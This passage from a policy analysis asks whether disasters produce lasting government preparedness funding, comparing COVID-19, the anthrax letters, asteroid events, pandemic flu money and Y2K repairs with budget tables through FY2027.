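Congress did pass an authorization, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. It set up a White House office for pandemic preparedness and made many changes to how health agencies work. IFP had complained that an earlier draft provided no new funding for medical countermeasures and mostly asked officials to report on their progress. The health agencies, like NASA after the 2005 asteroid survey act, received new duties without most of the money that supporters thought they needed.

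IFP argued for more spending based on an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens once every 100 years, the expected loss is $160 billion a year, and IFP concluded that the government could reasonably spend up to that much on prevention. That limit is too high, because no program could prevent all of that loss. But the proposed plan cost an average of $6.5 billion a year, so on the same assumptions it would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by a little over 4 percent.

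### The requests for more COVID-19 money

By 2022 Congress was also refusing to pay for the response. In March the White House asked for $22.5 billion for vaccines, treatments, tests and work abroad. Congressional leaders agreed to include $15.6 billion in the FY2022 spending bill, paid for partly by taking back aid promised to states. House Democrats from the affected states objected, and the leaders removed the COVID-19 money so that the rest of the bill could pass.

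Senate negotiators then reached a deal for $10 billion in April, but it stalled in a dispute over immigration policy at the Mexican border. In June the administration took about $10 billion from other COVID-19 work, including tests and protective equipment, to buy vaccines and antiviral drugs. It asked Congress for $22.4 billion in September and for roughly $10 billion in November. The spending law that passed in December included neither amount.

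Congress also took back some money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which settled a dispute over the federal debt limit, canceled $1.5 billion of the CDC's funding. Two later spending laws canceled more public health money from the American Rescue Plan Act.

### What happened to regular budgets

COVID-19 probably raised CDC's base budget, which excludes emergency money and programs such as free vaccines for children. That budget grew by 9.0 percent in FY2022 and 11.2 percent in FY2023, from about $7.6 billion to about $9.3 billion. Yearly changes had rarely exceeded 6 percent in the previous decade. Part of the increase went to a new budget line for the general capacity of health departments, which the pandemic had clearly shown to be weak.

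CDC's core budget then stopped growing. It fell by 0.2 percent in FY2024, stayed the same in FY2025 and fell by another 0.2 percent in FY2026, to $9.227 billion. That is about 21 percent more than in FY2021, but consumer prices rose slightly more over those five years, so the budget's purchasing power fell slightly. The core budget also pays for work on smoking, cancer and injuries, so it is only a rough measure of preparedness.

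Budgets for medical countermeasures are a more direct measure. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of ASPR, pays companies to turn promising vaccines, drugs and tests into approved products. It manages three budget lines: its own, for advanced research; Project BioShield, a program to buy medicines that began after the anthrax letters; and money for pandemic influenza. In FY2026, BARDA's own line received $1.05 billion and the three lines together received $2.21 billion, so figures for "BARDA" can differ by a factor of two depending on which lines they include.

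The table below lists these budget lines separately, in millions of dollars. Congress set the FY2020 amounts in December 2019, just before the pandemic. The FY2027 figures come from ASPR and from *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026), an analysis by NACCHO, the national association of local health departments.

| Budget line | FY2020 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
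|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA advanced research | 562 | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 | 1,060 |
| Project BioShield | 735 | 825 | 850 | 725 | 880 |
| Pandemic influenza | 260 | 308 | 308 | 308 | |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 705 | 980 | 1,000 | 938 | 1,060 |
| CDC grants for state and local preparedness | 675 | 735 | 735 | 350 | 750 |

The first four lines together grew 42 percent, from $2.26 billion in FY2020 to $3.21 billion in FY2026. Prices rose by a little over a quarter, so this funding can buy roughly a tenth more than before the pandemic. Most of the gain went to BARDA's own line, which almost doubled, and to the stockpile. Project BioShield and the state and local grants grew more slowly than prices.

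That increase is about $950 million a year, or about a seventh of the yearly average in the $65 billion plan. COVID-19 therefore passes the five-year test, but only in a limited way. Some of the added money remains, though far less than either the White House or its allies thought the country needed.

Parts of the law behind many of these programs lapsed during the same period. Congress had passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019, but several provisions expired at the end of September 2023, before the two chambers had agreed on a new version. In December 2024, congressional leaders put a renewal into a year-end spending bill, then dropped it along with many other items after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill. Funding continued despite the lapse, and BARDA's own budget line rose from $950 million in FY2023 to $1.015 billion in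 FY2024.

The pandemic also led to some lasting changes outside the United States. In 2022 a group of governments and foundations created the Pandemic Fund, based at the World Bank, to help poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. The fund can pay for preparation between outbreaks, and it awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. This is a small part of what the World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated these countries needed, which was about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding.

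### The cuts of 2025 and the fight over FY2027

In 2025 the second Trump administration began to cut public health programs without waiting for Congress. In March, HHS moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in grants left over from the pandemic, most of them to state and local health departments. States sued, and judges blocked some of the cancellations. By May 2026 HHS had ended 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2025 HHS also began winding down 22 BARDA projects worth almost $500 million. The projects were on mRNA vaccines, the type that had worked quickly against COVID-19.

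The administration's FY2026 request went further and proposed taking about $5 billion from CDC, although some CDC programs would have moved to a new agency (Faust 2026, *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*). The House proposed a cut of $1.8 billion and the Senate a cut of $0.1 billion. The final law left CDC's budget almost unchanged. The White House had also asked for $1.78 billion for BARDA's three budget lines and $750 million for the stockpile. Congress provided $2.21 billion for BARDA and $1 billion for the stockpile, more than either had received the year before.

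Congress also tried to make CDC spend the money as intended. In earlier years, a statement accompanying the spending law listed detailed amounts for CDC's programs, and agencies usually followed such amounts by custom. The FY2026 law made them binding. It also required HHS to support enough staff to carry out its legal duties and to warn the appropriations committees at least three days before canceling a grant. These rules suggest that many members no longer trusted the ordinary process to ensure that appropriated money was spent.

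The White House asked for large cuts again in FY2027. It requested $5.485 billion for CDC's core programs, a 41 percent drop that comes largely from moving programs elsewhere in HHS. Funding for the programs that would remain at CDC would fall by about 18 percent. NACCHO (2026) lists a proportionally larger cut to state and local preparedness grants, from $735 million to $350 million. The request would also provide no new money for the rapid response reserve fund.

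BARDA's own line would fall by $396 million, but about $105 million of that is staff costs that would move to a different budget line. CDC's program for emerging infectious diseases would grow by about $28 million, not counting programs moved into it from elsewhere in CDC. A small ASPR line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would grow from $10 million to $327 million, apparently to make more drug ingredients in the United States. The administration proposed cutting funding for vaccine development and local health departments while spending more on early detection and domestic supply.

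House Republicans did not accept the cuts to medical countermeasures. The House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) describes an increase of $105 million for them and another $184 million for CDC programs that deal with emerging threats. But the bill, which the committee approved on June 9, would cut CDC's total budget by about $1 billion from FY2026, to $8.1 billion, with most of the reduction coming from HIV prevention. It would also eliminate the main hospital preparedness grants, as the White House had proposed.

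The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health bill on November 16, six weeks after FY2027 began. Agencies are operating at FY2026 levels under a continuing resolution that expires on December 11 (NACo, *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills*, 2026). The most likely outcome is another temporary extension, into February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). The final decision would then fall to the new Congress that takes office in January, with Democrats in control of both chambers (Ladyzhets, *Congress’ latest 2027 budget drafts mention Long COVID and ME*, 2026).

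### The agencies' estimate of what they need

In July 2026, ASPR published an estimate that the four health agencies need $53.5 billion for medical countermeasures over FY2027 to FY2029. If funding stays flat, they will receive about $20 billion. BARDA accounts for most of the $33.5 billion difference, since it needs an estimated $33.2 billion and would receive $5.3 billion under flat funding.

These BARDA figures combine advanced research, Project BioShield and pandemic influenza. The estimate for FY2027 alone is $13.7 billion, about six times what Congress provided for the same three lines in FY2026. Officials in the same department therefore judged that BARDA needed eight times the $1.69 billion the White House had requested for those lines in April.

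"Flat" here means the amounts the White House requested for FY2026, not the larger amounts Congress provided. For BARDA and the stockpile, the difference is about $675 million a year. If Congress repeated its FY2026 appropriations for both, the three-year gap would be smaller, but still about $31.5 billion.

Pandemic influenza is the most expensive single threat in the estimate, followed by bacteria and other microbes that resist existing drugs. Another large cost arises when regulators approve a product that BARDA has bought through Project BioShield, because the stockpile may then have to pay for later purchases and replace doses as they expire. ASPR expects up to 13 products to move to the stockpile's budget in this way by FY2029, and it warns that some without ordinary customers could disappear if the stockpile cannot afford them. The stockpile would need more than $2 billion a year,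 about twice its present budget.

The estimate is useful for showing what existing plans would cost, but it is not an independent judgment of how much the country should spend, because the agencies that would receive the money prepared it without considering other priorities. The National Institutes of Health acknowledges that its own figures are too high. By contrast, the National Research Council's estimate for the asteroid search came from outside NASA.

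Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the document lacks a coherent plan, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. He argues that responsibility is spread among too many agencies, so the government will struggle to set priorities if Congress provides only part of the money. CIDRAP also reports that CDC's share would be 388 percent higher than under flat funding, but the agencies' table implies an increase of about 90 percent.

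### Why the effect was so weak

Fatigue is the most familiar explanation, but the first big failure came too early for forgetting to explain it. When the House bill's $16 billion shrank in the fall of 2021, COVID-19 was still killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. Later events seem to fit better. IFP argued in March 2022 that public support for preparedness was probably at its peak and would decline as memories faded, and CDC's budget stopped growing after FY2023. But the surveys by Gilens and colleagues found strong support for preventing disasters in both 2021 and 2023.

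People can tire of a subject without forgetting it. By late 2021 vaccines were widely available, and many voters and politicians wanted to talk about something else. A long emergency also keeps health officials busy responding just when interest in preparation is greatest. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to measure and shouldn't be assumed to explain every failed bill.

Many Republicans came to distrust health agencies because of disputes over school closures, masks and vaccine mandates. That distrust helps explain why the 2022 emergency requests, which needed Republican votes in the Senate, failed and why there were later attempts to shrink CDC. It doesn't explain what happened to the reconciliation bill, which Democrats could have passed without Republican votes because they controlled the White House and both chambers in 2021. They cut the preparedness money to make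 room for other priorities, and then could not agree on the bill.

The House bill for FY2027 is also hard to explain by distrust alone. Republicans on the committee voted to cut CDC as a whole, but they protected the stockpile and BARDA and gave slightly more to state preparedness grants. Distrust seems to have had more effect on which agencies and programs they supported than on whether they wanted any defense against epidemics.

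Cost probably mattered more in 2021 and 2022. Congress had already approved trillions of dollars in relief, and some members wanted to know how agencies had spent it before approving more. Inflation reached 9 percent in 2022 and made new spending harder to defend. The $65 billion plan would have cost only about 1.4 percent as much as the relief laws, so it was affordable in that sense. But it was competing for money with child care, health insurance and climate programs in a shrinking bill, and voters could see the benefits of those programs more easily.

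Spending limits also explain why CDC's budget later stopped growing, without assuming that memories of the pandemic faded. The Fiscal Responsibility Act capped most annual appropriations for FY2024 and FY2025, the two years after CDC's large increases. Under a cap, more money for one program usually means less for another. CDC kept its higher base funding in those years, which it might not have if Congress had lost interest completely.

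Another explanation is that a lack of money was not the main problem. At a May 2023 Senate committee hearing on renewing the preparedness law, Marty Makary called the idea that insufficient funding was to blame a "false narrative" and described the response as a bureaucratic failure (Makary 2023, *Remarks to the Senate HELP committee*). Makary was then a professor at Johns Hopkins University and became head of the Food and Drug Administration in 2025.

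Makary pointed out that a Johns Hopkins student had built a COVID-19 tracker that the CDC, with 21,000 employees, had failed to produce. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a $42 billion budget but left basic questions unanswered for months, such as how the virus mainly spread and how long people should isolate. Makary's research team found that researchers waited an average of five months for their money after the NIH decided to fund a COVID-19 study, and that the NIH spent 2.2 times as much on aging as on COVID-19 in 2020.

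The five-month delay is good evidence for Makary's view, because a larger budget would not have made the payments arrive sooner. The comparison with aging research is weaker evidence, because that research continues every year and Congress had settled the institutes' regular budget for that year before anyone knew about the virus. Still, an agency that cannot move money quickly in a crisis has a problem, and IFP, which wanted far more funding, agreed that money alone would not fix CDC.

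Makary's examples concern research and information during the response, so they provide little evidence about the cost of vaccines or supplies that the government has to buy in advance. Better management cannot make up for masks missing from the stockpile. Operation Warp Speed suggests that both money and organization matter. It produced vaccines in less than a year with $18 billion, unusually fast contracting and early research that the government had already funded. Whether or not more money would have helped, distrust of the agencies' competence may have made it easier for members of Congress to refuse their requests.

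## Do disasters usually bring money, and does money come without them?

Most disasters seem to change policy very little, and governments sometimes pay for protection before a disaster strikes them. The link between shocks and money looks stronger than it is, partly because people usually collect examples by starting with a program that exists today and looking back for the event that came before it. This leaves out shocks that changed nothing and programs that didn't need a shock.

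Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 and three fundamental changes in how the country managed floods. They linked each change to a flood, in 1868, 1987 and 2005. The other ten floods led to no such change, so studying only the three changes could make floods seem more likely to bring reform than they are.

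Glaus and colleagues chose the floods by their size, reach and damage, without regard to what the government did next. The three floods that they linked to reform were the costliest, with damage of 1.3 to 2.8 billion Swiss francs each. Deaths mattered less, and a flood that killed 27 people in 1910 led only to minor legal revisions. Even three out of 13 may be too many, because the last of the reforms was under way by 2001, four years before the flood that supposedly helped cause it. The study covered laws and goals, which can change without any change in spending.

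Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster*, found a similar result across 85 countries. Governments had rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. The study compared each country's disasters in 2007–2011, relative to its own history, with the change in its ratings by 2011–2015. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve their ratings more than others, and the relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, while Chile, which had also suffered exceptionally costly disasters, reported the second-largest improvement.

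These ratings are a rough measure. They leave out budgets, and officials may lower their own grades after a disaster exposes weaknesses, which would hide real progress. Still, if disasters regularly led governments to prepare better, some sign of it should have appeared across 85 countries.

### Four combinations of shocks and money

Sorting cases by whether a shock came first and whether money lasted gives four groups:

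| | Lasting money | Little or no lasting money |
|---|---|---|
| **Shock** | Biodefense after the anthrax letters; pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 (in part); US terrorism preparedness after the Tokyo sarin attack (in part) | Tunguska explosion, 1908; geomagnetic storm, 1989; Chelyabinsk meteor, 2013 |
| **No shock at home** | NASA's asteroid search from FY2011; AI safety institutes; pandemic influenza after 2005 (in part); year-2000 computer repairs (until the work was done) | Asteroid impacts before the late 1980s; pandemic influenza before 1997 |

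The familiar story that disasters bring money draws on the top left cell, which holds dangers with both a disaster and a program. The bottom right cell is probably the largest, but its cases are hard to find because a danger that has produced neither a disaster nor a program leaves few records. A danger can also move between cells over time, so a proper count would have to classify each danger year by year.

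### Three shocks with little or partial effect

On June 30, 1908, an asteroid or comet exploded over Siberia near the Tunguska River and flattened about 2,000 square kilometers of forest. The explosion was several times as powerful as the one over Chelyabinsk, but no government responded by looking for asteroids. Few people lived nearby, and the Russian government and public heard little about it. The first scientific expedition to reach the site arrived in 1927. Its leader, Leonid Kulik, had won Soviet support partly by suggesting that the ground might contain useful iron from a meteorite.

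Nobody had a proposal ready in 1908 either, since astronomers did not discover an asteroid that crosses Earth's orbit until 1932. But Tunguska is weak evidence that shocks fail to bring money, because few people heard about it and so it hardly counts as a focusing event.

The geomagnetic storm of March 1989 is a better test. A solar eruption disturbed Earth's magnetic field, which drove electric currents through the ground and into long power lines. Quebec's grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, and about six million people lost power for around nine hours. The storm also damaged a large transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey, which made the danger to the United States clear.

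Hydro-Québec, the province's power company, changed its equipment and operating procedures. In the United States, federal agencies set up a National Space Weather Program in 1995, mostly to coordinate work they were already doing. Federal regulators did not order standards to protect the grid from such storms until 2013. Congress created no large program to strengthen the grid.

One reason may be that power came back the same day and the storm left no memorable pictures of suffering. Another is that power companies own most of the equipment and can pay to protect it, then recover the cost from customers, so the natural remedy was regulation. Even a large regulatory response would not show up in federal budgets, though in this case the regulation was also slow.

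The Tokyo attack had more effect on US budgets. On March 20, 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The following year Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn, Richard Lugar and Pete Domenici, to train police, firefighters and medical workers in large American cities to handle chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. The government also helped cities organize medical teams for such attacks.

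This training cost tens of millions of dollars a year at first, far less than the billions that followed the anthrax letters. The money went more toward responding to an attack than toward research or medicines. The sarin attack was only an indirect argument for vaccines, because sarin is a chemical and the victims were in another country.

Even the modest increase had several possible causes. A bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City a month after the Tokyo attack, and officials were already worried about poorly guarded weapons in the former Soviet Union. The Tokyo attack probably shaped what the training covered, because firefighters were taught about nerve agents, which the Oklahoma City bombing didn't involve. It is harder to estimate how much of the increase in money was due to the Tokyo attack.

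### Flu money before a US outbreak

In 2005 and 2006 Congress voted $6.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic that had not begun. Health officials feared that H5N1, a bird flu that killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997, would begin to spread easily between people. It still mainly infected birds, but by November 2005 it had infected more than 120 people abroad and killed more than 60, according to Lister (2005), in *Pandemic Influenza*.

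Funding specifically for pandemic flu started small. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) dates it to FY2004, when Congress provided $50 million, half of what the White House had requested. In October 2004 production failed at a plant that supplied half of the country's injectable seasonal flu vaccine. Two months later Congress provided the full $100 million the White House had requested for FY2005. A supplemental appropriation in May 2005 added $83 million for HHS, and by July the department's request for FY2006 had reached $270 million.

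On November 1, 2005, President Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, although he said there was then "no pandemic influenza in the United States or the world" (CIDRAP News, *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic*, 2005). The request included $6.7 billion for HHS over three years, most of it to expand vaccine manufacturing in the United States. The first-year amount, $3.2 billion, was about twelve times what the department had requested in July. Only $251 million of the whole request was for detecting and containing outbreaks before they spread around the world (Office of Management and Budget, 2005).

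Since July, bird flu had spread to Europe, and Hurricane Katrina had raised doubts about how ready the country was for any disaster. In Congress, Senator Tom Harkin had sponsored two amendments on flu preparation, but California Healthline's *Senate Leaders Consider Funding Mechanism for Pandemic Flu Plan* reported that fiscal conservatives in the House wanted cuts elsewhere to help pay for the plan.

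Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005. Most of the shortfall from the request was money for the second and third years, which Congress left out. In June 2006 it added the $2.3 billion planned for the second year, bringing the total to about 85 percent of the original request.

Both sums came in emergency laws that also paid for hurricane recovery. Katrina therefore gave Congress a convenient way to pass the flu money, and probably added to its urgency. But the White House had already increased its flu request in July, before the storm, and the virus reached Europe while Congress was debating the response to Katrina. Without the hurricane, Congress might have approved a smaller sum or taken longer.

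Little of the increase lasted. HHS money designated for pandemic flu rose from $182 million in FY2005 to $5.68 billion in FY2006, then fell to $100 million in FY2007. These figures exaggerate the speed of the fall, because the FY2006 figure includes $2.3 billion meant for FY2007. The White House tried to move the program into regular appropriations, requesting $1.19 billion for FY2008. Congress included $764 million for HHS's emergency fund in a large spending bill, but Bush vetoed the bill in November 2007.

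Some regular funding did survive. The separate budget line for pandemic influenza received $260 million in FY2020, before COVID-19. Adjusted for inflation, that is about twice the regular appropriation for FY2005, though the two amounts may not cover exactly the same work.

DeLeo's *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems* (2010) uses bird flu as a case study of proactive policymaking, which he thinks people rarely associate with the United States. Congress funded flu preparations before the disaster it feared, so a country can pay for protection without first suffering the disaster in question. But deaths abroad, a vaccine shortage and a hurricane all came first, so funding may still require some alarming event.

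### A date in place of a disaster

The repair of computers before 2000 is a clearer counterexample. Programmers had long saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so many systems could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Without repairs, date calculations could go wrong in systems for benefit payments, air traffic control and defense, beginning at a time known in advance.

Federal agencies spent about $8.4 billion on the problem over five fiscal years. The figures below come from the Office of Management and Budget's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999). It was published two weeks before the deadline, so the last two amounts are estimates.

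| Fiscal year | Cost (millions of dollars) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | First congressional hearing |
| 1997 | 815 | Congress's auditors call the problem a high risk |
| 1998 | 2,622 | President Clinton creates a council to oversee repairs |
| 1999 | 4,130 | Congress provides $3.35 billion in emergency money |
| 2000 | 751 | The date arrives |

The Defense Department accounted for $3.6 billion of the total and the Treasury for $1.7 billion. The total leaves out upgrades that agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of repairs to state systems. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) gives a slightly different figure, $8.7 billion, because it added up the agencies' own reports, while the White House budget office removed some costs. In February 1997 agencies had expected to spend only $2.3 billion.

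Officials knew when the Year 2000 computer problem would strike, but they still did not act early. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that leaders had found it easy to put off repairs, which were hard to justify to taxpayers and shareholders. John Koskinen, who chaired the president's council on the problem, said that in many organizations it was "just another problem battling for scarce resources", according to Route Fifty's *The lesson of Y2K* (2000). The share of the government's most important systems that were ready rose from only 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent by December 1999.

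GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes a response to the Y2K problem that started slowly and grew stronger as the date approached, with pressure from congressional leaders and more than 100 hearings in four years. Its account doesn't involve any accident. The approaching date seems to have made the danger of further delay obvious, as a disaster might otherwise have done.

A deadline alone is not enough to secure funding. NASA missed the 2020 deadline in the asteroid survey act without immediate consequences, but nobody could postpone the Y2K deadline of January 1, 2000. Officials also knew that they might still be in office when their own payment systems failed, and technicians could show them the fault in advance by setting a test computer's clock forward. Few catastrophic risks both have a known date and can be demonstrated safely beforehand.

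Funding ended when the work was done, which was reasonable for a problem with a definite end, but attention to related problems also faded. The Senate committee disbanded on February 29, 2000. That September, GAO found that the government had not maintained the same central leadership on computer issues, even though audits had found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest agencies. Some agencies had also postponed other computer projects to pay for the repairs.

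After the New Year passed quietly, some people asked whether the threat had been real. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that the whole country had spent $100 billion, and it judged the expense necessary. But it was surprised by how few problems occurred in countries that had prepared less. It suggested that some of them depended less on computers than experts had assumed, and that others had made quick repairs late in 1999 using lessons from countries that started earlier. After tests late in 1999, the predicted failure rate for chips built into other equipment also fell to 0.001 percent, from 2 to 3 percent in earlier projections. The government probably needed to make many of the repairs, but may have paid for more checking than the danger justified.

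### What a fair test would require

To test whether shocks bring money, researchers need a list of shocks and a record of what followed each one, as in the Swiss study. To test whether money comes only after shocks, they need to start with spending increases and look at what came before each one. Even a complete list of disasters would leave out any increases that no disaster preceded.

Researchers should draw the list of increases from all budget categories, such as the roughly 60 that Baumgartner used, and choose the increases by size before looking for causes. They should also decide beforehand how long the money must last, and exclude increases that officials had settled before the shock. The duration rule needs care because a five-year test would count the year-2000 repairs as a failure even though the job was finished.

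The hardest decision is what counts as a shock. If only a harmful event of the same kind in the same country counts, the year-2000 repairs, the flu money and NASA's FY2011 increase all contradict the claim that money comes only after a shock. Supporters can save the claim by also counting foreign events, near misses and other kinds of disasters. But the more events they count, the more likely it is that one of them came before any given increase by chance.

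If qualifying events happen at random, on average once every five years, about 33 percent of two-year periods will contain at least one. If looser rules for what qualifies raise the average to one a year, the share rises to 86 percent. Researchers therefore have to compare the periods before spending increases with ordinary periods, using the same rules for both.

The choice of rules can determine whether large increases seem to follow shocks more often than chance predicts. If seven out of ten large increases followed a shock under the strict rules, chance alone would produce seven or more only about 2 percent of the time. Under the looser rules, even nine out of ten would be close to what chance predicts.

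## Why did the shocks have such different effects?

The anthrax letters killed five people, and the US government then spent billions of dollars more per year on biodefense for over a decade. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but regular budgets for pandemic preparedness ended up only slightly larger after inflation. The two asteroid events hurt nobody in the United States, and neither clearly raised spending. No single feature of the events explains all four results. The best explanation for the increase after the anthrax letters is probably a combination of a human enemy, the fear that followed September 11, and emergency money that did not have to compete with other programs.

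### The four cases side by side

The table uses the closest available measure of preparedness spending for each danger. For asteroids, this is NASA's search budget, which later became its planetary defense budget. For the letters, it is the broader count of biodefense spending. For COVID-19, it is the sum of four budget lines for developing, buying and storing medical countermeasures. The table excludes the COVID-19 relief laws.

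The starting figure for Shoemaker-Levy 9 comes from *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of a House hearing. NASA's Carl Pilcher testified that the agency had doubled its search budget to $3 million, so the earlier budget was about $1.5 million.

| | Shoemaker-Levy 9 (1994) | Anthrax letters (2001) | Chelyabinsk (2013) | COVID-19 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm in the US | None | 5 deaths, at least 17 other illnesses | None | More than 1 million deaths |
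| Yearly spending before | About $1.5 million | $1.33 billion | $20.4 million | $2.26 billion |
| First budget change | By 1998: search budget doubles | January 2002: $2.9 billion in emergency money | FY2014: search budget doubles, probably by a decision made before the meteor | March 2020: emergency money for the response; FY2022: CDC's core budget grows 9 percent |
| Yearly spending five years later | $3–4 million | $6.22 billion | $76 million | $3.13 billion |
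| Proposal ready beforehand | Yes | In part | Yes | In part |
| Agency to receive the money | NASA, with no dedicated office | HHS and the Defense Department | NASA, with no dedicated office until 2016 | HHS, including BARDA and CDC |
| Hostile actor to blame | No | Yes | No | No, though some politicians blamed China |
| Organized constituency | A few dozen scientists | Small before, large afterward | Scientists and a nonprofit, later a laboratory | Drug companies and health departments |
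| Partisan division | Little | Little | Little | Strong |

The last five rows involve judgment. "In part" for the anthrax letters means that there were research and grant programs but no overall plan. For COVID-19, it means that officials knew of many gaps but had no costed plan on the scale of the one the White House published in September 2021.

### How much of the increase lasted

A simple measure of persistence is the budget five years after a shock divided by the budget just before it, adjusted for inflation. The anthrax letters arrived around the start of FY2002, so we compare FY2007 with FY2001. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $1.327 billion for FY2001 and estimated $6.222 billion for FY2007. Consumer prices rose by about 17 percent in between, so the FY2001 budget was worth about $1.55 billion in FY2007 dollars. The FY2007 budget was about 4.0 times that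 amount.

The same calculation for the other cases gives these results:

| Shock and measure | Years compared | Price increase | Ratio after inflation | Yearly gain, in the later year's dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker-Levy 9, asteroid search | FY1994, FY1999 | 12% | 1.8–2.4 | $1–2 million |
| Anthrax letters, broader count | FY2001, FY2007 | 17% | 4.0 | $4.7 billion |
| Anthrax letters, civilian count | FY2001, FY2007 | 17% | 11.3 | $5.0 billion |
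| Chelyabinsk, all planetary defense | FY2012, FY2018 | 9% | 3.4 | $54 million |
| Chelyabinsk, without the DART spacecraft | FY2012, FY2018 | 9% | 1.6 | $13 million |
| COVID-19, four countermeasure lines | FY2020, FY2025 | 24% | 1.1 | $320 million |

(The COVID-19 comparison starts with FY2020 because Congress set that year's regular budget before the pandemic.)

The ratio makes increases look larger for programs that began near zero. The two counts of biodefense show almost the same gain in dollars, but the civilian ratio is nearly three times as high because that count starts at $414 million instead of $1.33 billion. Planetary defense has a ratio three times that of pandemic preparedness, although it gained only about a sixth as much money. The ratio for COVID-19 is also lower because much of its starting figure was for programs created or expanded after earlier scares, such as Project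 BioShield and the national stockpile.

A high ratio also doesn't show that the shock caused the growth. Officials had probably settled on $40.5 million for the FY2014 asteroid search before the Chelyabinsk meteor. By FY2018 the search was receiving $35 million, according to Dreier, and the rest of the planetary defense budget was for DART. After inflation, funding for the search was almost a fifth below the FY2014 figure.

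The COVID-19 ratio may be too high, since it counts the funding Congress provided rather than the amount agencies were able to use. Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) attributes part of the public health system's decline to staff cuts and interrupted funding in 2025 and 2026.

### Severity and cost

The number of deaths is a poor predictor of preparedness spending. COVID-19 killed at least 200,000 times as many Americans as the anthrax letters did, but the lasting increase in yearly preparedness funding that followed was less than a tenth as large. Severity does help explain relief spending, since Congress would not have approved $4.6 trillion for a mild epidemic.

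In 2005 and 2006, Congress provided $6.1 billion for flu before bird flu had caused any outbreak among people in the United States. This is evidence against the idea that Congress spends billions only after Americans have died, although the asteroid cases fit that idea.

Even a cheap proposal can wait years for funding, as the asteroid search did after Shoemaker-Levy 9. Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, told the House that the 1995 expert plan would cost $24 million over its first five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. Astronomers had found about 245 of an estimated 2,000 asteroids larger than a kilometer, and at their current pace they would need nearly a century to find 90 percent. At the same hearing, Dana Rohrabacher complained that NASA could find $50 million for the vice president's favored project to send back pictures of Earth, but not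 a few million for the asteroid search.

Congress was also willing to spend large sums on other kinds of security while it hesitated over pandemics. In the summer of 2021, Democrats were considering cutting new pandemic preparedness money from $30 billion to $5 billion, according to Common Dreams (2021). Days earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had agreed to add $25 billion to a $715 billion Pentagon budget. Smaller requests for public health also had limited success. CDC's budget for emergency preparedness rose from $840 million in FY2021 to $862 million in FY2022, according to Route Fifty's *'Chronic Underfunding' of Public Health Threatens Lives in US, Report Finds* (2022). That increase was less than 3 percent, in a year when prices rose by about 8 percent.

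The competition a proposal faces seems to matter more than its cost. After September 11, supporters of biodefense needed only to win a share of emergency money that Congress had already approved, while supporters of the pandemic plan had to compete for space in a shrinking bill. Competition explains how quickly money arrives better than how long it lasts, since very little of CDC's emergency money for COVID-19 became part of its regular budget.

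### An enemy to blame

Of the four shocks, only the anthrax letters were a deliberate attack. KFF Health News' *How the US Invested in the War on Terrorism* argues that for 20 years the country spent lavishly on fighting human terrorists and neglected natural disease. An enemy may attract money because it can choose to strike again, and because politicians fear looking weak if they do nothing. It also turns a health problem into a national security issue, on which both parties are used to spending heavily.

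The history of public health since 2001 gives this explanation some support. Sharfstein and Lurie (2023), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, point out that the SARS outbreak of 2003 showed how dangerous a natural disease could be. Yet the BioShield program, which Congress created the next year, still directed its billions at threats that terrorists might use. Some health departments had closets full of new computers and communications equipment for emergencies while their other divisions lost funding year after year.

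The four cases are consistent with the enemy explanation, but they test it only weakly because only one of them had an enemy. Two other cases are counterexamples. Bird flu brought billions in funding without an enemy, though most of that money was temporary. Terrorist attacks in the 1990s, including the Tokyo sarin attack, led to a program that prepared 127 local areas for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, but the program has had no federal funding since 2011, according to *Healthcare Preparedness*.

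Biodefense budgets stayed high even after the FBI blamed a US Army scientist for the 2001 anthrax letters. An enemy may therefore help a program get its first large budget but may not be needed to keep funding high.

### Plans, agencies and beneficiaries

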